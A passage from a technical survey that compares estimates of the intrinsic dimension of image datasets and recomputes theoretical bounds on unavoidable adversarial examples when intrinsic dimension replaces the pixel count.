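Pope and colleagues preferred maximum likelihood because the other three methods failed on pictures of a basenji generated by varying 10 entries of the generator's input. GeoMLE and the two-neighbour method gave estimates far above 10, and the graph method gave one far below it. But GeoMLE was accurate on high-dimensional cubes, where the two-neighbour method needed too many points, so GeoMLE's estimate of 96 for CIFAR-10 can't be ruled out. Implementation also affects the estimates. Pope and colleagues' two-neighbour estimate for the whole of CIFAR-10 is 11, while Salvatore and colleagues used the same method on single classes and got 21 for cats and 23 for trucks.

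### Noise, curvature and scale

Part of the disagreement arises because an object's dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured. A sheet of paper is three-dimensional at scales smaller than its thickness and two-dimensional at a few centimetres. Crumpled into a ball, it is roughly three-dimensional again at the scale of the ball. Noise gives the data manifold a thickness, which can raise the dimension measured at small scales, and curvature can raise it at large scales, as crumpling does for the paper.

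Nearest-neighbour methods measure dimension at the scale of the distances between neighbouring images, which depends on the size of the dataset. The nearest neighbour of a CIFAR-10 photograph is usually a visibly different photograph, so the estimate mostly reflects the directions in which whole pictures differ. An adversarial perturbation is much smaller than these differences, and the number of directions available to it may be different from the estimate.

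### Classes with different dimensions

A single dimension estimate for a dataset also hides differences between its images. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) propose in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that images lie on several separate manifolds, each with its own dimension. They argue, for example, that a handwritten 8 should take more numbers to describe than a 1.

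Brown and colleagues first tested whether the classes are separate. Many image generators are continuous functions that turn a random vector into a picture, so the pictures each one can produce form a connected set. If real images form disconnected sets, a single generator has to produce some pictures that belong to none of them. Brown and colleagues therefore compared one generator for the whole dataset with a group of generators, one per class, using the same amount of computation. They measured picture quality with FID, a standard score in which lower is better. Separate generators improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. When they divided the images at random instead of by class, the scores were worse than with one generator, so the extra parameters don't explain the improvement.

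The evidence is weaker for two other datasets. On SVHN, the random division scored better than the division by class. On CIFAR-100, separate generators did much worse than a single one, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small number of images in each class.

They then applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to each class separately. For several values of k, the estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN. On CIFAR-100, three networks were less accurate on classes with higher estimates, but the correlations were only between −0.24 and −0.27, so dimension accounts for roughly 6% to 8% of the variation in accuracy between classes.

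Mixing classes can hide these differences. Brown and colleagues used a version of BigGAN with 120 latent entries to generate 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers, and the estimated dimension was 22. They generated another 64,000 with only one free entry, and the estimate was 3. For the two sets together it was 5. This follows from averaging the inverses of the separate estimates, which gives their harmonic mean, 5.3. An estimate for a whole dataset is therefore pulled towards its lowest-dimensional images.

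The estimate of 3 also shows that nearest-neighbour estimates can be too high. Pictures with one free entry lie along a curve, so their dimension is at most 1. Brown and colleagues rounded their estimates up, but the unrounded value was still above 2.

### Counting directions with a diffusion model

Methods that rely on distances between images can't measure the dimension at scales smaller than the gaps between the images. A diffusion model can be used to estimate it at smaller scales. This is a neural network that learns to remove random noise from images, and it can generate new images by starting from pure noise. The network can also be used to calculate the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the density of noisy images. The score points in the direction in pixel space in which this density rises most steeply.

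Suppose clean images lie on a d-dimensional manifold and a little noise with standard deviation σ pushes them off it. At a distance h from the manifold, the density of noisy images is roughly proportional to $e^{-h^2/2\sigma^2}$, so the score points almost straight back to the manifold, with length $h/\sigma^2$. The density changes much more slowly along the manifold, so the score has only a small component in that direction. If the manifold were a flat sheet in three dimensions, every score would lie along the line perpendicular to the sheet. In n dimensions, the scores around one image spread over the n − d directions perpendicular to the manifold.

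Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) used this property in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* to estimate the dimension of three image datasets, closely following an earlier method. They made many slightly noisy copies of an image, computed the score at each copy and collected the scores in a matrix. The matrix's singular values, $s_1,\dots,s_n$, measure the overall size of the scores along each of n perpendicular directions. In the ideal case, n − d singular values are large and d are close to zero.

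Kiani and colleagues tested the procedure by training diffusion models on points from spheres. In a space of 20 dimensions, spheres of dimension 2, 10 and 18 gave estimates of 3, 10 and 17. In 100 dimensions, spheres of dimension 10, 50 and 90 gave estimates of 12, 47 and 82, and only the last of these was off by more than three.

They then applied it to images at two sizes, 28 by 28 pixels and 12 by 12. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and FMNIST contains pictures of clothing.

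| Dataset | Estimate at 28 × 28 (n = 784) | Estimate at 12 × 12 (n = 144) | Range over the ten classes at 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.0 | 29.8 | 66 to 120 |
| KMNIST | 168.9 | 52.9 | 128 to 205 |
| FMNIST | 299.1 | 39.8 | 125 to 596 |

The estimate for MNIST at full size is more than seven times the nearest-neighbour figure of 13. Among the digits, the estimate is lowest for 1s and highest for 2s, with 8s close behind at 114, which is consistent with Brown and colleagues' argument about 1s and 8s.

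The estimates also depend on resolution. Shrinking the images divides the pixel count by 5.4 and the estimate for MNIST by 3.3, so the dimension grows with the number of pixels, though more slowly. For FMNIST, the estimate falls faster than the pixel count. These results come from only two sizes of small grey images, but if the same holds for photographs, the intrinsic dimension used in a concentration bound would grow with resolution.

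Scale probably explains much of the difference between 97 and 13. The noisy copies lie close to the original digit, so the method can pick up slight variation, such as in the grey pixels along the edge of a stroke, that barely affects the distances between different digits. But no training images lie that close, so the estimate depends on how the network fills the gaps between them. Kiani and colleagues trained the image models on 10,000 images but used 100,000 points for the spheres, which are much simpler shapes in far fewer dimensions. The checks on spheres therefore don't show that the method is accurate for digits.

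The way they count directions may also inflate the result. They don't set a threshold for "close to zero". Instead, they use a ratio called the stable rank, which for this purpose amounts to

$$\hat d=\frac{\sum_i (s_{\max}-s_i)^2}{\max_i\,(s_{\max}-s_i)^2},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. A direction with a singular value of zero counts as 1, a direction with the largest value counts as 0, and the others count as fractions. Suppose a digit had only 13 directions with singular value zero, and nearly all of the other 771 had two thirds of the largest value. Each of those would count as one ninth, and the formula would give about 99. For the spheres, the singular values fell in a clear step, which keeps the fractions small. Kiani and colleagues report that the scores of real images also cluster in the perpendicular directions. But 97 is the true number of free directions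 only if the singular values in the other directions are nearly equal.

### Estimates from likelihood and from denoising

A different way to find d is to measure how quickly the density falls as noise increases. Let t be the variance of the noise in each pixel. Noise spreads the probability on a d-dimensional manifold over a layer whose thickness is proportional to $\sqrt t$ in each of the n − d perpendicular directions. The density at the manifold is then proportional to $t^{-(n-d)/2}$, so

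$$\ln p=-\frac{n-d}{2}\,\ln t+\text{constant}.$$

Doubling the variance of the noise on an MNIST digit should lower the log density by 267 if d is 13, and by 238 if d is 97. A model that returns the density of an image at different noise levels therefore gives an estimate of d.

*A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) relates d to a diffusion model's training error. If the noise is small enough for the manifold to look flat and the density constant, the suitably scaled error is at least d plus a term for the manifold's thickness. A real network's error is larger than the best possible one, so estimating d from that error tends to give too high a figure. The paper also allows d to differ between images, since the data may lie on several manifolds of different dimension.

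Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, measured this variation on ImageNet photographs that they had reduced to grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, so n is 4,096. They trained a network to return the log density of an image at any noise level, and defined the effective dimension around an image x at noise variance t as

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}(x,t)=\frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}\left\|x-\hat x(y)\right\|^2,$$

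where y is a noisy copy of x and $\hat x(y)$ is the best possible reconstruction of the clean image from y. Denoising can remove noise that pushes an image off the manifold. It can't remove noise along the manifold, which turns the image into another plausible image. Each direction along the manifold therefore leaves a squared error of about t, and dividing the total by t counts the directions. If t is 0.0001 and the remaining squared error is 0.01, the effective dimension is 100. Guth and colleagues prove that the effective dimension also equals n minus the rate at which the average log density around x falls as $\tfrac12\ln t$ increases. In the formula for ln p above, that rate is n − d.

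At noise variances between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻², the effective dimension varied from image to image across almost the whole range up to 4,096. Pictures of small objects on blank backgrounds had low-dimensional neighbourhoods even at small noise levels, while densely textured pictures had nearly 4,096 dimensions even at fairly large noise levels. A common adversarial budget of 8/255 per pixel corresponds to a noise variance of about 10⁻³, which is within this noise range. Guth and colleagues conclude that the results challenge simple versions of the manifold hypothesis, and that the dimensions are still too high to explain how networks learn image densities from so few examples.

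Some of the high dimension estimates come from the model and the file format. The network gives every possible image a density above zero, so the effective dimension must approach 4,096 as the noise vanishes, whatever the data look like. Images also store brightness in 256 steps, and noise with a variance below about 10⁻⁵ is smaller than one step. Neither effect explains the wide range of dimensions at variances a thousand times larger.

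The accuracy of the network's density is harder to judge. Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 images and got nearly identical densities, so the result doesn't depend much on which images the network saw. But both networks could have the same bias, and training isn't guaranteed to find the true density.

Guth and colleagues also report that image data show no concentration of measure, but they mean concentration of log density. In a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, almost all samples have nearly the same log density, whereas the densities of the ImageNet test images differed by a factor of up to about 10^14,000. That variation doesn't settle whether images are concentrated in the sense of the concentration function, because data in a single tiny ball are concentrated once ε exceeds the ball's width, however much the density varies inside it.

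Their results do support the view that images are localized, since the average log density implies that natural images fill only about one part in 10^4,670 of the volume of all possible grey images of this size. Images can therefore be extremely localized even if many of them have nearly full-dimensional neighbourhoods.

### The range for each dataset

For each dataset, the lower end of the range for intrinsic dimension is fairly firm, but the upper end is much less certain. The lower ends come from nearest-neighbour estimates, whose main error is to be too low. These estimates describe variation at about the distance between neighbouring images, while the upper ends reflect variation at much smaller distances, closer to the size of adversarial perturbations.

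| Dataset | Ambient dimension n | Nearest-neighbour estimates | Evidence for higher values | Range that the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 15, and 25 from GeoMLE | 97 on average from a diffusion model, and up to 120 for one digit | about 13 to 120 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 7 to 26, and 96 from GeoMLE | An estimate of only 28 after adding 256 dimensions of noise | about 20 to several hundred |
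| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | Up to nearly 4,096 for textured images at 64 × 64 | about 40 to several thousand, with no firm upper limit |

For MNIST, the upper end of the range is less than a sixth of the pixel count, and the flaws in the diffusion-based count suggest that the true figure is lower. For CIFAR-10, the neighbour method cannot rule out a dimension as high as the upper end, because the noise experiment shows that the method can miss hundreds of dimensions. For ImageNet at full size, the upper end is based on much smaller grey images, and the dimension there varies so much between images that no single value of d describes the dataset.

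## Where does dimension enter the theorems on unavoidable adversarial examples?

The evidence is consistent with an intrinsic dimension for ImageNet of between about 40 and several thousand, compared with 150,528 pixel values per image. Using the intrinsic dimension instead of the pixel count would weaken the theorems on unavoidable adversarial examples by an amount that depends on where the dimension enters each one. Some theorems have it in an exponent, while in others it isn't in the formula and matters only when comparing the size of a perturbation with the typical norm of the data.

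### Error rate and distance on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, invented a dataset simple enough to analyse mathematically. It consists of two concentric spheres in n-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each data point is drawn at random from one of the spheres, and the classifier has to tell which. A classifier that compares the point's distance from the centre with a threshold of 1.15 never makes a mistake.

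Their theorem concerns classifiers that do make mistakes. If a classifier gets a share α of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest misclassified point is at most of order

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt n},$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, because a normal variable stays below 2.33 standard deviations 99% of the time.

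The proof starts from an isoperimetric inequality of 1977. Among error regions of equal area, the one farthest on average from the other points is a cap, the part of the sphere above a certain height. In high dimension, the height of a random point is close to normally distributed with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, so a cap covering a fraction α of the sphere begins at a height of about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/\sqrt n$. Nearly all other points lie close to the equator, so their distance from the cap is about the same as this height. On a globe of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the area is a small disc around the pole, on average about 1.4 away from a random point. In 500 dimensions, the edge of such a cap is only 0.104 above the equator. This argument is a sketch of a proof because it uses the normal approximation, but Gilmer and colleagues sampled a million points on real caps and found close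 agreement.

The distance is much more sensitive to the dimension n than to the error rate. Multiplying n by four halves the distance, and restoring it by improving the classifier would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

The theorem sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error at a given error rate, and trained networks came close to it. With n = 500, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones without error. An attack that could move points only along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. At an error rate of one in ten million, the theorem would allow an average distance of at most 0.23. Sixty more networks, of three designs and with training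 sets of five sizes, also lay near the limit for their error rates.

In this work, one of the designs, a network that squares its inputs, learned a perfect boundary from unlimited training data and then had no adversarial examples. The limit applies only when α is above zero, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues are wrong to describe the work as showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier.

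The sphere has intrinsic dimension n − 1 and ambient dimension n. These are practically equal, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Classes that are unevenly spread over the sphere

Shafahi and colleagues allow each class c to have its own density on the unit sphere, as long as the density has a ceiling. They write $V_c$ for the peak density relative to the uniform density. Suppose the classifier gives label c to at most half of the sphere. Then a random image of class c is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

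$$1-V_c\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}.$$

The proof applies the half-sphere bound to the set of all points with a label other than c. The ε-expansion of this set misses at most a share $\sqrt{\pi/8}\,e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$ of the sphere's area. Images of class c are safe only in the missed part, so at most $V_c$ times that share of the class is safe.

The proof measures ε as distance along the surface. The straight-line distance between two points is never longer than the distance along the surface, and the largest change in a single coordinate is never larger than the straight-line distance, so the bound also holds for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

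The bound gives no guarantee once $V_c$ exceeds about $1.6\,e^{(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$, which is 7.4 million for n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1. A class confined to a fraction v of the sphere's area has a $V_c$ of at least 1/v, so the bound gives no guarantee for a class that fits into less than one part in 7.4 million of the area. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because in 3,072 dimensions a cap that begins only 0.093 above the equator is already that small.

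### The cube, where n drops out of the exponent

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in an n-dimensional cube of volume 1. The sphere argument does not carry over directly, because the shape that expands least in a cube depends on its volume and on ε. Shafahi and colleagues instead derive their bound from the normal distribution, for which the shape that expands least is known.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality concerns random vectors with n independent standard normal coordinates. Among all sets with the same probability, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, expands least. Only the coordinate perpendicular to the boundary affects how much a half-space grows. If its probability is Φ(a), expanding it by s raises the probability to Φ(a + s). Every other set A with probability Φ(a) therefore satisfies

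$$\mu(A_s)\ \ge\ \Phi(a+s).$$

The inequality has the same form for one coordinate as for a million.

Applying Φ to each coordinate of a normal vector turns it into a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4, so two vectors at distance s land at most $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$ apart. Now take any set that fills half of the cube. The normal vectors that land in it have probability one half, and expanding them by $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon$ raises this to at least $\Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon)$. All the added vectors land within ε of the original set, so the ε-expansion in the cube misses a volume of at most

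$$1-\Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon)\ \le\ \frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

The last step uses the standard estimate $1-\Phi(x)\le e^{-x^2/2}/(x\sqrt{2\pi})$. If $U_c$ is the peak density of class c in the cube, an image of the class is safe with probability at most $U_c$ times this volume.

### A factor of two in the published bound

Shafahi and colleagues print the exponent as $-2\pi\epsilon^2$, but it should be $-\pi\epsilon^2$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the correct exponent and call the extra factor of 2 a typo in the statement of the theorem, but the error comes from the appendix of Shafahi and colleagues' paper, where the estimate for the tail of the normal distribution lacks the factor of one half in its exponents. That paper's introduction and its theorem on the existence of adversarial examples have the correct factor of π.

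The printed version is false for the set of points in the cube whose coordinates average at most one half. By symmetry, this set fills half the cube. A point lies outside the set's ε-expansion if its coordinates add up to more than $n/2+\epsilon\sqrt n$. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/12}$, so this threshold is 3.46ε standard deviations above the mean. For ε = 2 and n = 3,072, about two points in a trillion lie outside the expansion. The printed formula gives an upper bound of one in a trillion, and the corrected one gives three in ten million.

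The correction raises the perturbation at which the bound takes effect by a factor of up to $\sqrt2$. For reaching 99% of the cube from any half of it, the printed formula gives an ε of 0.70 and the corrected one gives 0.95, regardless of n.

### How n returns through the length of an image

More than 99% of the unit cube lies within ℓ2 distance 1 of any set that fills half of it, whether the images have 784 pixel values or 150,528. But a uniformly random point in the cube has a typical norm of about $\sqrt{n/3}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values, so a change of 1 is smaller relative to the norm when $n$ is larger. Shafahi and colleagues instead compare the change with the cube's diameter, $\sqrt n$.

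They also prove a bound for attackers who may change a few pixel values by any amount. If ε is now the number of values the attacker may change, the chance that an image of class c is safe is at most $2U_c\,e^{-\epsilon^2/n}$. As n grows, ε only has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$ to keep this bound the same. The table applies both bounds to images spread uniformly over the cube, for which $U_c=1$.

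| Ambient dimension n | Typical norm | An ℓ2 change of 1 as a share of the typical norm | Values to change so that at most 1% of images are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 16.2 | 6.2% | 65 (8.3% of them) |
| 3,072 | 32 | 3.1% | 128 (4.2%) |
| 150,528 | 224 | 0.45% | 894 (0.6%) |

Changing the unit of perturbation size also puts n back into the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measure a perturbation by its mean squared change per pixel value, $v=\epsilon^2/n$. The exponent $-\pi\epsilon^2$ then becomes $-\pi n v$, which has the same form as the exponent on the unit sphere. The two forms of the theorem are equally strong.

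For the ℓ∞ norm, the cube bound doesn't depend on n. The formula is the same as for ℓ2, but a useful ε is now well below 1, because no pixel value can change by more than 1. With the common budget of 8/255, a set that fills half of the cube expands to fill at least 53.1% of it. This bound can hardly be improved. If a classifier looks only at whether the first pixel is brighter than one half, the set of images with a darker first pixel expands to 50% + 8/255, which is also 53.1%, however many pixels the images have.

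The density ceiling $U_c$ is the other place where n can enter the cube bound, and it can make the bound vacuous. Suppose that the images of a class are spread evenly over the part of the cube in which every pixel value is below one half. That part has volume $2^{-n}$, so $U_c$ is $2^n$, and the bound is vacuous until ε reaches about $0.47\sqrt n$. For n = 3,072 that is 26, which is larger than the typical norm of an image in the class, 16.

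A class can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even when the bound is vacuous. If a classifier divides this smaller cube equally between two labels, the theorem applies to the cube after rescaling, and almost every image in it lies within 0.5 of a point with the other label. The density ceiling compares the class with all of pixel space, even when all the data lie in the same small corner of it.

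### Lévy families and the number of independent parts

Mahloujifar and colleagues use the inequality that the adversarial risk is at least the concentration function at the classifier's error rate. The inequality holds for any distribution and does not involve dimension. Dimension enters only when someone computes the concentration function of a particular distribution.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* does this for a large group of distributions at once, the normal Lévy families. Such a family has one space for each n. If a set has at least half of the probability, its expansion by a distance b misses at most

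$$k_1\,e^{-k_2 b^2 n},$$

with constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ that do not depend on n. The unit spheres form such a family, with $k_1=\sqrt{\pi/8}$ and $k_2=1/2$, if n counts the dimensions of the surface. Other examples are the cube, the standard normal distribution after rescaling, and the group of rotations.

Now take a classifier with error rate α. A first expansion brings the error region to more than half of the probability, and a second one brings it to all but a share δ. The two distances add up to

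$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k_1/\alpha)}{k_2 n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k_1/\delta)}{k_2 n}}.$$

The published theorem puts the sum of the two logarithms under a single root, which gives a shorter distance than its proof supports. On the sphere, it would imply that a set with 1% of the area grows to 99% when expanded by only $4.07/\sqrt n$. But a cap with 1% of the area begins $2.33/\sqrt n$ above the equator and has to grow to the same distance below it, so it needs $4.65/\sqrt n$. The sum of two roots gives $5.75/\sqrt n$, which is valid but larger than necessary. Both versions give the same rate of $1/\sqrt n$.

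Lowering the error rate helps a classifier very little because α appears inside a logarithm. If α falls from 1% to one in a million, the first distance grows by a factor of 1.8. On the unit sphere with n = 3,072, the theorem guarantees that most points lie within 0.5 of an error unless the error rate is below about $10^{-167}$. The guarantee doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, as with the concentric spheres. If an adversarial example only has to change the classifier's own label, no initial error is necessary, and the paper's appendix derives bounds for this definition from the same concentration function.

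Elsewhere the paper gives the necessary perturbation as $\sqrt n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$ because it uses a different unit. The first is the number of pixel values changed, and dividing it by $n$, the total number of pixel values, gives the small share of the image that changed, $1/\sqrt n$.

The most general example also counts changed values. If the n parts of an input are independent, whatever their individual distributions, an inequality due to Talagrand implies that at most a fraction $e^{-b^2/n}/\alpha$ of inputs lie more than b changed parts away from a set of probability α. If the error rate is 1%, an attacker who may change 169 of 3,072 independent parts can therefore push at least 99% of inputs into the error region.

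In this example n is the number of independent parts. A photograph has fewer of these than it has pixels, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and it may have none that are strictly independent. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* suggests that natural spaces are more likely than not to be Lévy families, but leaves open whether images form a concentrated space.

### Images as a smooth function of Gaussian variables

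Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator g turns a latent vector z of d independent standard normal numbers into an image g(z), much as BigGAN does. In the simplest case, smooth means that moving the latent vector by a distance s changes the image by at most Ls, for a fixed number L called the Lipschitz constant. The images do not need to fill any part of pixel space.

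A classifier divides the images into K classes, and so it also divides the latent vectors into K regions. Take region i and let $\Phi(a_i)$ be the total probability of all the other regions. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, expanding those other regions by s gives them a probability of at least $\Phi(a_i+s)$. The expansion must therefore take up a share of at least $\Phi(a_i+s)-\Phi(a_i)$ from region i. A latent vector in that share can reach another label by moving at most s, which changes the image by at most Ls. Setting s = η/L and adding up the K regions, which don't overlap, gives

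$$P(\text{another label within }\eta)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\Phi\left(a_i+\frac{\eta}{L}\right)-\Phi(a_i)\right].$$

If no class has more than half of the probability, the right-hand side is at least

$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}.$$

In Theorem 1 of the paper, the perturbed image is itself an output of the generator, so the theorem guarantees a perturbation that stays on the manifold. An attacker who may also leave the manifold needs a perturbation no larger than this one. The theorem applies even to a perfect classifier, because the perturbation only has to change the classifier's label.

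Neither the pixel count nor d appears in these formulas, but the number of classes has a large effect. For a perturbation of size L, the first formula gives a probability of 68% for two equally likely classes, 89% for ten and 98% for a thousand.

The dimension comes in when Fawzi and colleagues interpret the result. They set η = 2L, for which the second formula gives a probability of 83%, and ask whether 2L is small. The average length of z lies between $\sqrt{d-1}$ and $\sqrt d$. If one rescales the images so that their average length matches that of z, the perturbation is at most

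$$\frac{2L}{\sqrt{d-1}}$$

of the typical norm. With L = 1, that is 20% for d = 100, the size of the latent vector in their experiments, and 2% for d = 10,000. A smooth generator with many latent variables therefore implies small adversarial perturbations for every classifier.

But d in this formula is the number of inputs to the generator, which anyone can increase without changing the images. Suppose g uses 40 latent variables, and someone adds 60 more that it ignores. The images and their adversarial examples stay the same. The average length of z rises from about 6.3 to about 10, so the rescaled images are longer, and the Lipschitz constant grows by the same factor. The ratio is unchanged because in the original units it is 2L divided by the average length of g(z), and d does not appear in it. More latent variables make the relative perturbation smaller only if they lengthen the images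 while L stays fixed.

The argument also depends heavily on the generator being smooth. Fawzi and colleagues allow generators that jump, so that the classes can lie on separate manifolds, a structure that Brown and colleagues' experiments support for some datasets. If a tiny change in the latent vector can move the image by a distance J, the formulas hold with η − J in place of η, and they give no guarantee for perturbations smaller than J.

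The bound is exact if the generator stretches all distances by the same factor and the classifier has a flat boundary in the latent space. Other boundaries make the classifier less robust, and for them d can matter directly. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a latent space divided into unit cubes, with two labels alternating as on a checkerboard. The probability that a point lies within η of the other label is then at least $1-(1-\eta)^d$. For η = 0.05 and d = 100, this is 99.4%, while the general bound for two equal classes guarantees only 4%. A bound for all classifiers must also hold for those with flat boundaries, so it can't include this effect.

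Fawzi and colleagues also apply the theorem to human vision, which is a classifier too. If natural images came from a smooth generator with very many latent variables, small changes to most pictures would alter what people see in them. They conclude that if people are robust to small changes, a realistic generator must have few latent variables or be discontinuous.

### The place of the dimension in each theorem

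| Theorem | Assumed data | Where the dimension stands | Other constants | Covers a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere of radius 1 | Average distance to an error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ | Error rate α | No |
| Shafahi and colleagues, sphere | Any density with a ceiling on the unit sphere | Exponent $(n-1)\epsilon^2/2$ | Peak density $V_c$ | Yes |
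| Shafahi and colleagues, cube, ℓ2 | Any density with a ceiling in the cube | Not in the exponent $\pi\epsilon^2$; only in the typical norm, which grows as $\sqrt n$, and in $U_c$ | Peak density $U_c$ | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues, cube, ℓ∞ | The same | Only in $U_c$ | Peak density $U_c$ | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues, few changed values | The same | Exponent $\epsilon^2/n$, and in $U_c$ | Peak density $U_c$ | Yes |
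| *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* | Any normal Lévy family | Exponent $k_2b^2n$ | $k_1$, $k_2$ and error rate α | Only if a changed label is enough |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth function of d normal variables | Not in the bound; only in the typical norm, which grows as $\sqrt d$ after rescaling | Lipschitz constant L and the class probabilities | Yes |

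## What happens to the bounds when intrinsic dimension replaces the pixel count?

The sphere bound is the easiest to recompute, because the dimension stands in its exponent. Suppose that the images of a dataset spread evenly over a d-dimensional sphere inside pixel space. A set that fills half of this sphere grows, when expanded by ε, until it misses at most $\sqrt{\pi/8}\,e^{-d\epsilon^2/2}$ of the area. Setting the missing part to 1% and solving for ε gives

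$$\epsilon=\sqrt{8.28/d}.$$

This distance is measured along the surface in units of the radius, so it is also the size of the perturbation relative to the typical norm if the sphere is centred on the origin of pixel space. The generator bound of Fawzi and colleagues implies that a perturbation of $2/\sqrt{d-1}$ of the typical norm is enough to change the classification of at least 83% of images, if the generator's Lipschitz constant is 1 after rescaling.

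The table gives the values of both formulas for the pixel count and for the estimated intrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimensions of 13, 26 and 43 are nearest-neighbour estimates from Pope and colleagues at k = 20, and 97 is the average that Kiani and colleagues obtained for MNIST from a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Dimension in the formula | Sphere: relative perturbation that takes any half to 99% | Generator: relative perturbation that changes 83% of labels |
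|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 (pixels) | 0.103 | 0.071 |
| MNIST | 97 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| MNIST | 13 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 (pixels) | 0.052 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 (pixels) | 0.0074 | 0.0052 |
| ImageNet | 43 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

When the intrinsic dimension replaces the pixel count, the perturbation in the bound grows by the square root of the ratio between the two, a factor of about 8 for MNIST, 11 for CIFAR-10 and 59 for ImageNet. ImageNet has by far the strongest guarantee of the three when the bound uses the pixel count, but its guarantee is less than twice as strong as MNIST's when the bound uses the intrinsic dimension.

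### How large these perturbations are

Two random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere lie almost at right angles, about 1.57 apart along the surface. A perturbation of 0.80 is about half that distance. So on a sphere with the dimension estimated for MNIST, the theorem guarantees only that an attacker can succeed by moving about halfway to an unrelated image, which is not a small change.

Usual attack budgets are far below this. Shifting every pixel value by 8/255 changes an image by 5.4% of its length if pixel values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This percentage is the same for every image size because both lengths grow as $\sqrt n$. With the pixel count as the dimension, the sphere bound guarantees that attacks within this budget succeed on 99% of points for ImageNet, and barely does so for CIFAR-10. With d = 26 or d = 43, the required perturbation is eight to ten times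 the budget. On a 43-dimensional sphere, expanding a half-sphere by 5.4% of the radius covers only about 64% of the sphere's area.

Solving the formula for d gives the dimension at which the guarantee returns. A relative perturbation of 5.4% reaches 99% of the sphere once d is about 2,800. MNIST has fewer pixels than that, and CIFAR-10 would need an intrinsic dimension nearly as large as its pixel count. The evidence allows such a value only for ImageNet, where it comes from densely textured pictures in one experiment on small grey images.

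Smaller disagreements about d matter much less, because the bound depends on the square root of d. In their work on CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues give a two-neighbour estimate of about 24 for natural images, and using 24 instead of 26 raises the sphere figure from 0.56 to 0.59. A dimension of 500, which the evidence for CIFAR-10 doesn't rule out, would lower it to 0.13, still more than twice the budget.

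The choice between the two kinds of estimate matters more for MNIST. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) introduced dimension estimation with diffusion models and reports that the method is more accurate than established statistical estimators, especially on manifolds of higher dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the maximum-likelihood figures for images severe underestimates and cites diffusion-based values of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Taking 152 for all of MNIST would give a relative perturbation of 0.23, well below the 0.80 at d = 13 but more than double the 0.103 from the pixel count.

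The formula slightly overestimates the distance an attacker needs. A half-sphere grows to 99% of the sphere at a distance about a fifth shorter than the bound gives: 0.63 of the radius at d = 13, 0.45 at d = 26 and 0.35 at d = 43. If the error region is instead a cap with 1% of the sphere, these distances double, to 0.71 at d = 43.

### What the substitution assumes

None of these figures has been proven for photographs. The figures in the sphere column assume that the data is spread evenly over a round sphere of dimension d, and nobody has evidence that any image dataset looks like that.

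Even if a dataset did form a sphere, its centre would be the average picture rather than a black one. The radius would then be the typical distance from that average, which is shorter than the typical norm. If it were half the typical norm, every figure in the sphere column would halve as a share of the image's norm, and a dimension of about 700 would be enough to bring the guarantee within the usual budget.

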